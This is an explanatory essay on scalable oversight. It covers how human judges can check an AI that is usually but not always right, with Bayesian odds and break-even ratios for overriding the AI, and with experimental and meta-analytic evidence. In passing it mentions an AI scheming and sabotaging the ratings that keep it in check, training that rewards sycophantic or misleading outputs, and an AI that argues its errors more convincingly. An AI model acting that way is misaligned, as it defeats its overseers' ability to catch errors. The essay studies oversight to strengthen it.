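# Why it is hard to help human judges with an AI that is usually but not always right

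## What the judge sees and why help is needed

Organisations that build or use AI systems rely on people to judge whether the systems' answers are right. These people often cannot tell on their own, so they get help from an AI, such as an argument for the answer, a critique of it, or a set of search results. Research on such help is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight, and aims to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. A common and difficult case is an AI that is right more often than the person checking it but is still sometimes wrong.

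Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put freelancers in the United Kingdom in this position. One question asks which of two sentences, A or B, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers. The sentences differ in only one word, which is *klaku* in A and *krixa* in B. The freelancer first moves a slider to show how likely each answer seems, leaving it at 50–50 if they have no idea. The freelancer then presses a button to see an answer from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 breaks down the English sentence, translates the opening words that A and B share, states that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and concludes that A is correct.

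The argument is tidy and may well be right, but each step rests on a claim about Lojban that readers who don't know the language cannot check from their own knowledge. Of the 116 participants, three reported ever having learned a constructed language. The instructions add only that the AI's answers are "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Recchia and colleagues had chosen their 48 questions, on law and surgery as well as Lojban, so that GPT-4 got 36 of them right. The freelancers did not see that figure, but they could search the web for about twenty minutes per question before giving a final probability.

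The *judge*, called a "rater" in many studies, is the person who must decide whether an answer is right. The *assistant* is the AI whose answer, argument, evidence or critique the judge sees. *Deference* means accepting the AI's answer every time. It requires no effort or knowledge of Lojban, and it scores 75 percent on these questions, so it is a demanding baseline for any more sophisticated form of help.

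### Why people check AI outputs

Much of this judging is used in training. Developers ask people to rate a model's outputs or choose between them, then adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that if raters cannot tell good work from bad, training may reward outputs that merely look good, including misleading claims and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers also need judgments to measure how accurate or safe a model is (evaluation) and to catch harmful behaviour in systems already in use (monitoring). According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), a mistake at one stage carries over into the others.

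Outside the laboratory, the judge may also hold a veto. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a person who must prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and whose corrections may also serve as training data. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight and asks overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision from those who step in only on exceptions and those who set objectives and review overall performance. The freelancers with the Lojban question are in the first group.

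All of these jobs depend on the person being able to tell a good output from a bad one. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described a point after which people's ability to supervise falls behind what models can produce. Raters already find some tasks hard, such as checking single factual sentences from Google's Gemini models, which is partly why Jain and colleagues chose to study that task.

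Hiring experts only partly solves the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* observes that even the best experts know one narrow area, so there may be nobody qualified to check an answer that draws on several fields. A cardiologist might be able to rule out one option but have no view on the rest. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes the same time, attention and expertise that the organisation adopted the AI to save.

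The judge can therefore be given an AI assistant, an approach Jain and colleagues call rater assistance. The assistant points out flaws in an output or takes over part of the work, such as finding sources. But it may be no more reliable than the system being judged, and may even be the same model. In the Lojban experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions that half of the judges received for checking them.

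### Why keep a person at all

If the AI is more accurate on average, the simple solution is to let it do the judging too. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, by former Google DeepMind researchers who founded a nonprofit to study human judging, says that most work in the field already substitutes language models for human judges. The researchers attribute this partly to cost and speed, and partly to a widespread expectation that people will matter less as AI matches or exceeds them, but they think people will have something to add for many years.

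Their main reason is that people and AI systems make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues note that an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots and fall for the same deceptive inputs. Jain and colleagues add that a model can beat people across a field and still fail unexpectedly on particular problems in it. A mixed team might also be harder to game than either party alone, since a model that learned to exploit one party's weakness would still have to get past the other. This reason depends on the person catching errors, which won't happen if the judge has knowledge the AI lacks but drops it on seeing a confident answer.

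Jain and colleagues also argue from values. They say that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about what they want, and that their values keep changing, so someone has to keep asking them. When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues made the same argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one reader objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disown their answers on reflection. Bridgers replied that people remain the source of information about human values, however hard it is to draw out, and imagined a carefully chosen group deliberating over principles that an AI had drafted from their answers. The reader agreed that people are the source but rejected the need for a committee, because a committee is a physical system and an AI that could accurately predict its verdict would not need to convene it.

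The word "accurately" is important there, because the obvious way to establish that such predictions are accurate is to compare them with what real people decide. In any case, the argument from values mostly holds even if judges are poor at catching mistakes, because people who say what they want aren't correcting anyone. The argument weakens when people must approve a long document drafted by an AI and foresee what its rules would do, because they are then in the same position as the Lojban judge.

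Trust is the third consideration. A capable AI might scheme, pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate, and might sabotage the ratings meant to keep it in check. People can do that too, but Jain and colleagues note that societies have far more practice in deciding which people to trust and in guarding against the bad ones. The founders of Sampura Research call oversight by trusted humans "an uncorrelated layer of defense". It is a defense only if the judge sometimes notices wrong answers that a saboteur has made to look right, since a judge who accepts whatever looks right would let them all through.

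Law and accountability are one reason to have a human judge, but critics object that a judge can meet a formal requirement without catching any errors. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats the charge that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape responsibility for the harm. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in businesses, warns of false assurance where the law or a company's rules mandate a reviewer who cannot do the checking. If AI alone keeps outperforming people working with AI, which Jain and colleagues regard as the default course, they see little rationale for keeping people in most decisions. Apart from the argument from values, then, the case for a human judge depends on whether adding one improves on the AI alone, which experiments can measure.

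### One AI arguing, or two

The forms of help differ in who argues for what. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers before the judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In consultancy a single AI argues for a single answer. Under *assigned consultancy* the experimenter tells it which answer to defend, and arranges for that answer to be right half the time. Under *open consultancy* the AI chooses the answer itself. The Lojban judges faced open consultancy. (Fabien Roger, who coined the term, had in mind an AI that developers have also trained to be convincing; Recchia and colleagues use it without that condition.)

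Experiments on debate have often used assigned consultancy as their comparison. Its equal numbers of right and wrong answers have a statistical advantage, because a study can measure equally well how judges handle each. But they also mean that a judge who always defers to the AI is right only half the time. Suppose a judge rejects half of the AI's wrong answers but also one in six of its right ones. Over 48 questions, an assigned consultant gives 24 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The judge keeps 20 of the right ones and corrects 12 of the wrong ones, scoring 32, while deference would have scored 24. With an open consultant that is right on 36 questions and wrong on 12, the same judge keeps 30 right answers and corrects 6 wrong ones, scoring 36, the same as deference. The judge is equally skilled in both experiments, but gets eight more answers right than deference would in the first and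 no more in the second.

The two designs also give the judge different expectations. A judge who knows that the consultant is wrong half the time has no reason to favour its answer, while one who knows that it is usually right starts out inclined to agree. Recchia and colleagues suspect that real overseers will be inclined to agree with the AI even when nobody has shown them its answer, because they can guess it. Someone hired to evaluate a system may well assume that it is very competent, since otherwise nobody would pay for the evaluation.

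An AI told to defend an answer it would not have chosen may also argue badly, particularly if its training rewarded truthfulness, and a weak argument can alert the judge that the answer is wrong. An open consultant chooses which answer to defend, so its wrong answers are its own mistakes and the judge doesn't get this clue.

Psychologists have named two ways that relying on an AI can go wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. On the Lojban question, a judge with automation bias would read GPT-4's argument and simply settle on A. Confirmation bias could come in later, if the judge looked up *klaku*, found "cry", and never asked whether anything else in the argument was doubtful.

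### Three scores

An experiment on whether help works needs to measure the accuracy of the judge alone, the AI alone, and the judge with help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* was an early study to compare all three, for people who could chat with an unreliable model. The AI's accuracy alone is also what a judge would score by always agreeing with it, so leaving it out makes the help look better than it is. If judges go from 50 percent alone to 70 percent with an assistant that is right 75 percent of the time, they have gained 20 points, but they would have gained 25 by agreeing with everything it said. Judge and AI achieve *complementarity* when they are more accurate together than either is alone.

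Researchers need an answer key to score anyone, but they are studying cases where people cannot check the answers. They solve this with sandwiching, in which the judges know less than the AI and the answer key comes from experts who know more. One expert wrote the Lojban questions and another validated them.

How well a judge does alone is harder to measure than it sounds. In the Lojban experiment, the first slider setting records a guess before any research, so comparing it with the final answer combines the effect of the AI with the effect of twenty minutes on the web. Recchia and colleagues therefore added a group of ten who searched without seeing any AI answer. Jain and colleagues ran a new unassisted group alongside their assisted ones, reasoning that raters improve with practice and may do better or worse at different times.

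The unassisted score also matters for defining misplaced trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out a simple usage in which over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. But a judge who guesses between two Lojban sentences will be wrong half the time even without AI, so it would be odd to blame the AI for all of those errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. In this stricter sense, *over-reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and the judge alone would have been right. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring the AI's answer when it is right.

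An overall average can hide both. Bridgers said in her talk that assistance may raise overall accuracy and still leave people less accurate than they would have been alone on the cases the model gets wrong. We can therefore split the helped judge's score into *AI-right accuracy*, on the cases the AI gets right, and *AI-wrong accuracy*, on the others. A judge who always defers to the AI scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Neither figure means much by itself, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) insists that tests measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A judge who rejected everything GPT-4 offered in the Lojban experiment would have caught all 12 of its mistakes but finished with 12 correct answers out of 48.

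## How much weight a usually correct answer deserves

The Lojban judge would get 36 answers right by always deferring to GPT-4. To do better, the judge has to reject some of GPT-4's answers, and most of the rejected answers have to be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, probability theory gives a rule for when to reject the AI's answer, based on how often the AI is right and how reliable the judge's own view is.

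### The odds rule

If the AI is right with probability *a* and the judge knows nothing else, the odds in favour of the AI's answer are *a*/(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1.

Now the judge studies the question without looking at the AI's reasoning and forms a view. If the judge is right about such questions 60 percent of the time, the odds that this view is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, the judge multiplies the AI's odds of being right by 1.5 if the two agree and divides them by 1.5 if they disagree. Agreement raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 percent. Disagreement lowers them to 2 to 1, so the AI's answer still has a 67 percent chance of being right and the judge should accept it.

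A judge who is right 80 percent of the time has 4 to 1 odds of being right. When this judge and the AI disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 3 to 4, a 43 percent chance, so the judge should override the AI's answer.

Several weak pieces of evidence can together count as much as one strong piece. Each independent check that is 60 percent reliable and contradicts the AI divides the odds that the AI is right by 1.5. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, its odds start at 3 to 1, and it takes three such checks to make its answer more likely wrong than right. If it is right 95 percent of the time, its odds start at 19 to 1, and it takes eight. Three web pages that copied the same dictionary entry count as one check because they aren't independent.

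The freelancers in the Lojban experiment could not have applied the rule exactly, because "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" fits both an AI that is right 60 percent of the time and one that is right 99 percent of the time. A judge who is 80 percent reliable should override an AI with 75 percent accuracy but follow one with 90 percent accuracy, because when the judge and the more accurate AI disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the AI's favour.

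If neither the judge's reliability nor the AI's varies from question to question, a judge who follows the rule does only as well as the more accurate of the two would alone. The 60 percent judge should side with the AI in every disagreement, and so scores 75 percent, while the 80 percent judge should never side with it, and so scores 80 percent. Judge and AI can achieve complementarity only if the reliability of at least one of them varies and the judge has some idea of when it is higher or lower.

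Suppose a judge is 95 percent reliable on a fifth of the questions and can only guess on the rest. This judge scores 59 percent alone. If they keep their own answers on the fifth they know about and accept the AI's answers elsewhere, they score 79 percent, four points more than the AI's 75 percent. A judge who is 59 percent reliable on every question cannot improve on the same AI's score.

### The break-even ratio

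The two scores defined earlier, AI-right accuracy and AI-wrong accuracy, combine into the accuracy of the judge with help:

team accuracy = *a* × AI-right accuracy + (1 − *a*) × AI-wrong accuracy

Deference scores *a*. A judge who does anything else gains (1 − *a*) × AI-wrong accuracy from corrected errors, and loses *a* × (1 − AI-right accuracy) from right answers they have spoiled. The gain exceeds the loss only if

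AI-wrong accuracy ÷ (1 − AI-right accuracy) > *a*/(1 − *a*)

To match the AI's accuracy, a judge must correct its wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil its right ones, by a factor equal to the odds that the AI is right. That factor is 3 for an AI that is right 75 percent of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. The rates must differ because, although each correction offsets one spoiled answer, there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

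If an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, a judge who corrects 40 of its 100 errors raises the number of right answers to 940. But if the judge also changes 40 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, which is only 4.4 percent of them, the total falls back to 900. The table gives this break-even point for other levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Required ratio of correction rate to spoiling rate | Share of right answers that a judge who corrects 40% of errors can spoil before losing to deference |
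|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A judge whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. Someone who corrects 40 percent of an AI's errors and spoils 10 percent of its right answers raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the AI is 75 percent accurate. With an AI that is 90 percent accurate, the same rates lower accuracy by 5 points.

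The ratio also explains an apparent contradiction in how researchers describe these failures. If the Lojban judge accepts 9 of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and spoils 6 of its 36 right ones, the judge scores 33. Accepting everything would score 36, because the judge corrects only 3 answers and spoils 6. Yet most of the judge's mistakes come from accepting wrong answers, which seems to call for more scepticism. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to this contradiction in published work. A team that does worse than its AI seems to rely on the AI too little, yet several studies of such teams had attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations.

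So far, both kinds of mistake have counted as equally bad, but often one is worse. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another paper by the same group, uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, so it is worth taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Similarly, if letting a harmful output through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the ratio the judge needs with a 95 percent accurate AI falls from 19 to 1.9. An experiment that scores only accuracy can therefore undervalue a suspicious judge.

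### Rejecting a quarter of the answers

A judge who hears that the AI is right 75 percent of the time may feel that they ought to reject about a quarter of its answers. If they can't tell which quarter, this is a mistake. Accepting a random 75 percent of the answers gives

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

or 62.5 percent, well below the 75 percent from deference. The first term covers right answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that they happen to reject. Each answer that the judge rejects at random has three chances in four of having been right. This strategy, random matching, gets the overall proportion of rejections exactly right and still loses 12.5 points.

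The proportion of an AI's answers that a judge accepts tells us little about how well they judge. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate the possible accuracy of a person who accepts two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The person scores 100 percent if they reject only wrong recommendations, 33.3 percent if they reject only right ones, and 55.6 percent on average if they reject at random.

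In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) divide decisions on two-answer questions into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. Final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the person correctly overrode it, minus the share where they wrongly did so. The person improves on the AI's accuracy only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

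A form of help can raise a judge's score without making the judge better at spotting wrong answers. Suppose a judge sees 100 answers from an AI with 75 percent accuracy and overrides 20 of them, 8 correctly and 12 wrongly, for a score of 71. One form of help makes the judge more trusting, so that they override only 10, 4 correctly and 6 wrongly. Another makes them slightly more discerning, so that they still override 20, but 9 correctly and 11 wrongly. Both raise the score to 73. The trusting judge is no better at telling which answers are wrong, since 40 percent of their overrides are correct, as before. Increasing their trust further can raise the score to at most 75, which they would get by never overriding the AI. Schoeffer makes the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that when people's overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is right, "blindly"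 accepting more of its answers raises expected accuracy.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) use two quantities to work out how much a judge could add to an AI's accuracy. The *opportunity* is the share of cases where the judge is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* is the share where the judge is wrong and the AI is right. A judge who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, so the opportunity is the most a judge can add.

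The ceiling also equals the judge's accuracy plus the risk, since both sums count every case that at least one party gets right. So the most that a perfect chooser can gain over the better party is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If either is zero, one party is right whenever the other is, and choosing between them can't improve on that party's accuracy.

Take the case where an AI is right 75 percent of the time, a judge is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the judge is right in 15 percent of cases (the opportunity), only the AI is right in 30 percent (the risk), and at least one of them is right in 90 percent (the ceiling). When the two disagree, the AI is therefore right twice as often as the judge, which matches the 2 to 1 from the odds rule.

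But under the odds rule, this judge should defer every time, which scores 75 percent. The judge can gain the other 15 points only if something about the individual cases shows who is right. The ceiling can be high even when the judge knows nothing. A judge who flips a coin will be right on half of this AI's errors, which gives an opportunity of 12.5 percent and a ceiling of 87.5 percent. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of around 13 percent on a large set of safety-related tasks, and that figure probably includes some lucky guesses too.

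A better measure would ignore luck and count only what a sensible person could use. Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper defines one. It assumes an ideally rational judge who knows how often each combination of evidence goes with each correct answer. The value that a piece of information adds to the AI is the best score this judge could expect from the AI's answers and that information together, minus the best score the judge could expect from the AI's answers alone. The coin flipper's answers add nothing, and neither do those of the judge who is 60 percent reliable on everything. The answers of the judge who is 80 percent reliable add five points. Those of the judge who knows a fifth of the questions well add four points, provided that the information includes which fifth that is.

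Guo and colleagues also run the calculation in the other direction, to measure what the AI's predictions add to decisions people have already made. In their crowdsourced experiment, people's decisions improved more over working alone when the AI model provided more information that they lacked. But this is a case of the AI helping the person, whereas a judge's job is to supply information that the AI lacks.

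Their earlier paper applies an ideal judge of this kind to experiments that other researchers had run. Here the judge sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks one of the two. Guo and colleagues split the gap between this judge's performance and people's actual performance into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from people siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from siding with it about as often as they should, but on the wrong cases.

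In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal judge barely improved on it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying complementarity, since almost none was possible. In another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small fraction of the possible improvement. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

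When every case is different, nobody has a record of how often similar answers are right, so an estimate of the benchmark can give the ideal judge the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiments with similar cases grouped together, which understates what an ideal judge could do, and reached the same conclusions.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

The odds rule assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In practice, their mistakes often have a common cause, such as a misleading source or an ambiguous question. The table compares unrelated errors with overlapping ones. In both cases, the AI is right 75 percent of the time and the judge is right 60 percent of the time.

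| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 55 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 30 | 20 |
| Only the judge right (opportunity) | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Ceiling | 90 | 80 |
| AI's accuracy when the judge agrees | 82% | 73% |

The judge should still side with the AI when they disagree. The difference between risk and opportunity always equals the difference between the two parties' accuracy, so overlap in their errors cannot change which of them is more likely to be right. When their errors are unrelated, a judge who agrees with the AI has good reason to be more confident. With the overlapping errors in the right-hand column, however, the AI is slightly less accurate when the judge agrees than it is on average, so agreement gives the judge no reason to be more confident.

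The judge's errors are likely to overlap more with the AI's if the judge reads the AI's argument before forming a view, because the argument will shape that view. Even without that, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of AI models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, which supports the idea that a person is a more independent checker than a second AI.

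An AI's average accuracy may also differ from its accuracy on the question at hand. An AI that is right on 95 percent of one half of the questions and 55 percent of the other half is right 75 percent of the time overall. When they disagree, a judge who is 60 percent reliable throughout should follow the AI on the first half and override it on the second, which would make the judge right 77.5 percent of the time. A judge who knows only the average would always defer to the AI and be right 75 percent of the time. Worse, the average may come from a different kind of question, as when a company tests an AI on routine contracts and then sends the judge only the unusual ones.

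Finally, the judge may have no view apart from their reaction to the AI's argument. That reaction is useful evidence only if wrong arguments tend to sound worse than right ones. Suppose the judge finds 90 percent of right arguments convincing and 60 percent of wrong ones. Wrong arguments are then four times as likely as right ones to be unconvincing, so an unconvincing argument lowers the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1 to 3 to 4, and the judge should reject it. This policy scores 77.5 percent. If the AI gets a little better at defending its mistakes, so that 70 percent of wrong arguments convince the judge, the score falls to 75 percent, the same as accepting every answer. At 90 percent, the judge's reaction is no evidence of whether an answer is right, and rejecting the unconvincing arguments amounts to rejecting answers at random.

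### The broken leg

Psychologists argued about when to override a usually correct prediction long before language models existed. In the 1950s Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did as well or better. Meehl also described a case in which any sensible person would override the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg.

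Under the odds rule, the equation gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cinema, and the broken leg is strong enough evidence to far outweigh them. The example works well because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost everyone with a newly broken leg stays at home, and the equation did not take the injury into account. A clinician's feeling that a patient is somehow different has none of these advantages. It might be right, but it may shift the odds by a factor closer to 1.5 than to 1,000.

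In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that broken legs exist and that a person who spotted only those would improve on the formula. But when clinicians could see a statistical prediction and were free to change it, they found too many exceptions, and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Dawes and colleagues suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but noted that nobody had tested this properly.

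In a recent study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed methods that allow for the missing outcomes. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. So some judges do have good reasons to override the algorithm, and a ban on all overrides would lose their contribution while preventing the other judges' mistakes.

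The argument applies only partly to a language model. Meehl's equation had a short list of inputs, so the sociologist could see that it contained nothing about legs. A judge who reads GPT-4's translation of a Lojban sentence can't easily tell which facts about the language went into it. A decisive fact that the judge thinks was left out may already be reflected in the translation, and the judge may not notice one that really was left out because the AI's argument appears to cover it.

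### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

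People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results by using only whichever of the two was better.

The average conceals a sharp split:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better party alone (Hedges' g) |
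|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices is statistically significant. The judge with the Lojban question is in the worse group in both comparisons, because the judge is choosing between set options and the AI knows more than the judge does.

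Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between people who are stronger and weaker than the AI with one study that kept the design, interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73 percent, people scored 81 percent and the two together scored 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored only 55 percent, and the two together scored 69 percent. If the errors had been unrelated, the best possible joint scores would have been about 95 percent for birds and 88 percent for reviews. In theory, then, participants could have gained a lot from working with the AI on the reviews too, but they scored four points lower than if they had always accepted its answer.

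Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and it fits the point that a judge's reliability has to vary in ways the judge can recognise. Luck may also explain part of it. A person who guesses between "genuine" and "fake" will sometimes be right where the AI is wrong, which raises the highest accuracy the two could reach together on reviews but gives no one a way to reach it.

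The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one of them. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline slightly exaggerates the shortfall, since the higher score is more likely to have benefited from chance. Publication bias is less likely to explain the shortfall, because journals would presumably favour studies in which the combination succeeded. More than 95 percent of the systems left the final decision to the person, so the findings mostly concern people who can override an AI, as a judge can. Whether the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

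Recchia and colleagues point out that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, where they found no overall effect in either direction. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This suggests that the 2022 and 2023 result was not a sign that newer systems or better designs were solving the problem.

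AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 experimental results came with a score for the AI alone. The other 91 percent can show that AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

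That gap affects how to read the update's more encouraging findings. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The same pattern would appear if explanations simply persuaded people to accept more answers from a better AI. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both measures, including the comparison with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a hypothesis for new experiments to test, because they did not assign experiments to these designs and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

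## How people use advice they know to be fallible

A person working with an AI tends to do worse than the better of the two would alone, and this can happen in two ways. The person may study the question, form a view, and then give it too much or too little weight against the AI's. Or they may stop studying the question and so have no view of their own to weigh. Psychologists have mostly studied the first problem in people advised by formulas and simple machines, and the second in people who monitor automated equipment. Experiments with language models now provide evidence on both.

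### Ignoring a rule that works

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a simple rule and told them how accurate it was. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe one of the experiments. Participants took a baseball quiz, then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They could see each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and where his team had finished. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75 percent of the time. People who had done well on the quiz used the rule less, were more confident, and got fewer answers right than people who had done badly.

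In another experiment, students predicted which other students had won academic honours, using a formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Arkes and colleagues told them its accuracy and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid students mostly used the formula and got 66 percent right. Students earning ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. The money probably made them try harder, but they did so by second-guessing a formula that was more accurate than their own judgment.

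Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether overconfidence was the cause. They asked 114 undergraduates to play a lawyer and predict whether prospective jurors supported a terminally ill patient's right to end their own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw each one's age, party, drinking habits, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. About half of the participants could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right in 74 percent of these cases.

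Participants clicked the button in only 30 to 43 percent of cases, depending on whether they had received feedback in an earlier round. They scored 65 percent with the equation available, compared with 61 or 62 percent for people who never had it. They would have scored 70 percent if they had relied only on the juror's view of premarital sex.

Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked participants about the cases where they thought they had disagreed with the equation. There were only two possible answers, so either the participant or the equation had to be right each time. Participants who had received no feedback estimated that they had been right in 61 percent of these disagreements, and those who had received feedback estimated 49 percent. The true figure was about 25 percent for both groups. The equation was therefore right about three times as often as the participants when they disagreed,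 but participants treated the two as roughly equal.

Participants stayed overconfident even after learning the correct answer to each of 120 practice cases. In a third experiment, more elaborate feedback comparing participants' confidence with their accuracy reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied on the equation more and scored higher. This is better evidence that overconfidence causes people to neglect advice than the baseball result, where the confident people also differed in what they knew. Overconfidence isn't the only cause, though, since participants who liked statistics more also consulted the equation more.

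Professionals behave similarly. When doctors in one emergency room no longer had to use an accurate aid for diagnosing heart disease, they used it for 2.8 percent of patients. One explanation, which Sieck and Arkes relay from other researchers, is that the benefit of such an aid is only statistical. An aid may be right for 87 percent of patients and the doctor for 74 percent, but the doctor can't tell from these figures which of them is right about a particular patient.

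### Preferring one's own opinion

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice. A person guesses the year of a historical event, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. If the first guess is 1760, the advice is 1800 and the final answer is 1770, the person has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice had a weight of 25 percent. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 50 percent.

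Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency called egocentric discounting. This reduces accuracy most when the adviser is better than they are. If a person's guesses are typically off by 20 years and an adviser's by 10, the best weight for the advice is 80 percent, because each estimate should be weighted in proportion to one over its squared error. The typical error is then about 9 years. Someone who gives the advice only 30 percent has a typical error of about 14 years, which is better than their own guess but worse than the adviser's.

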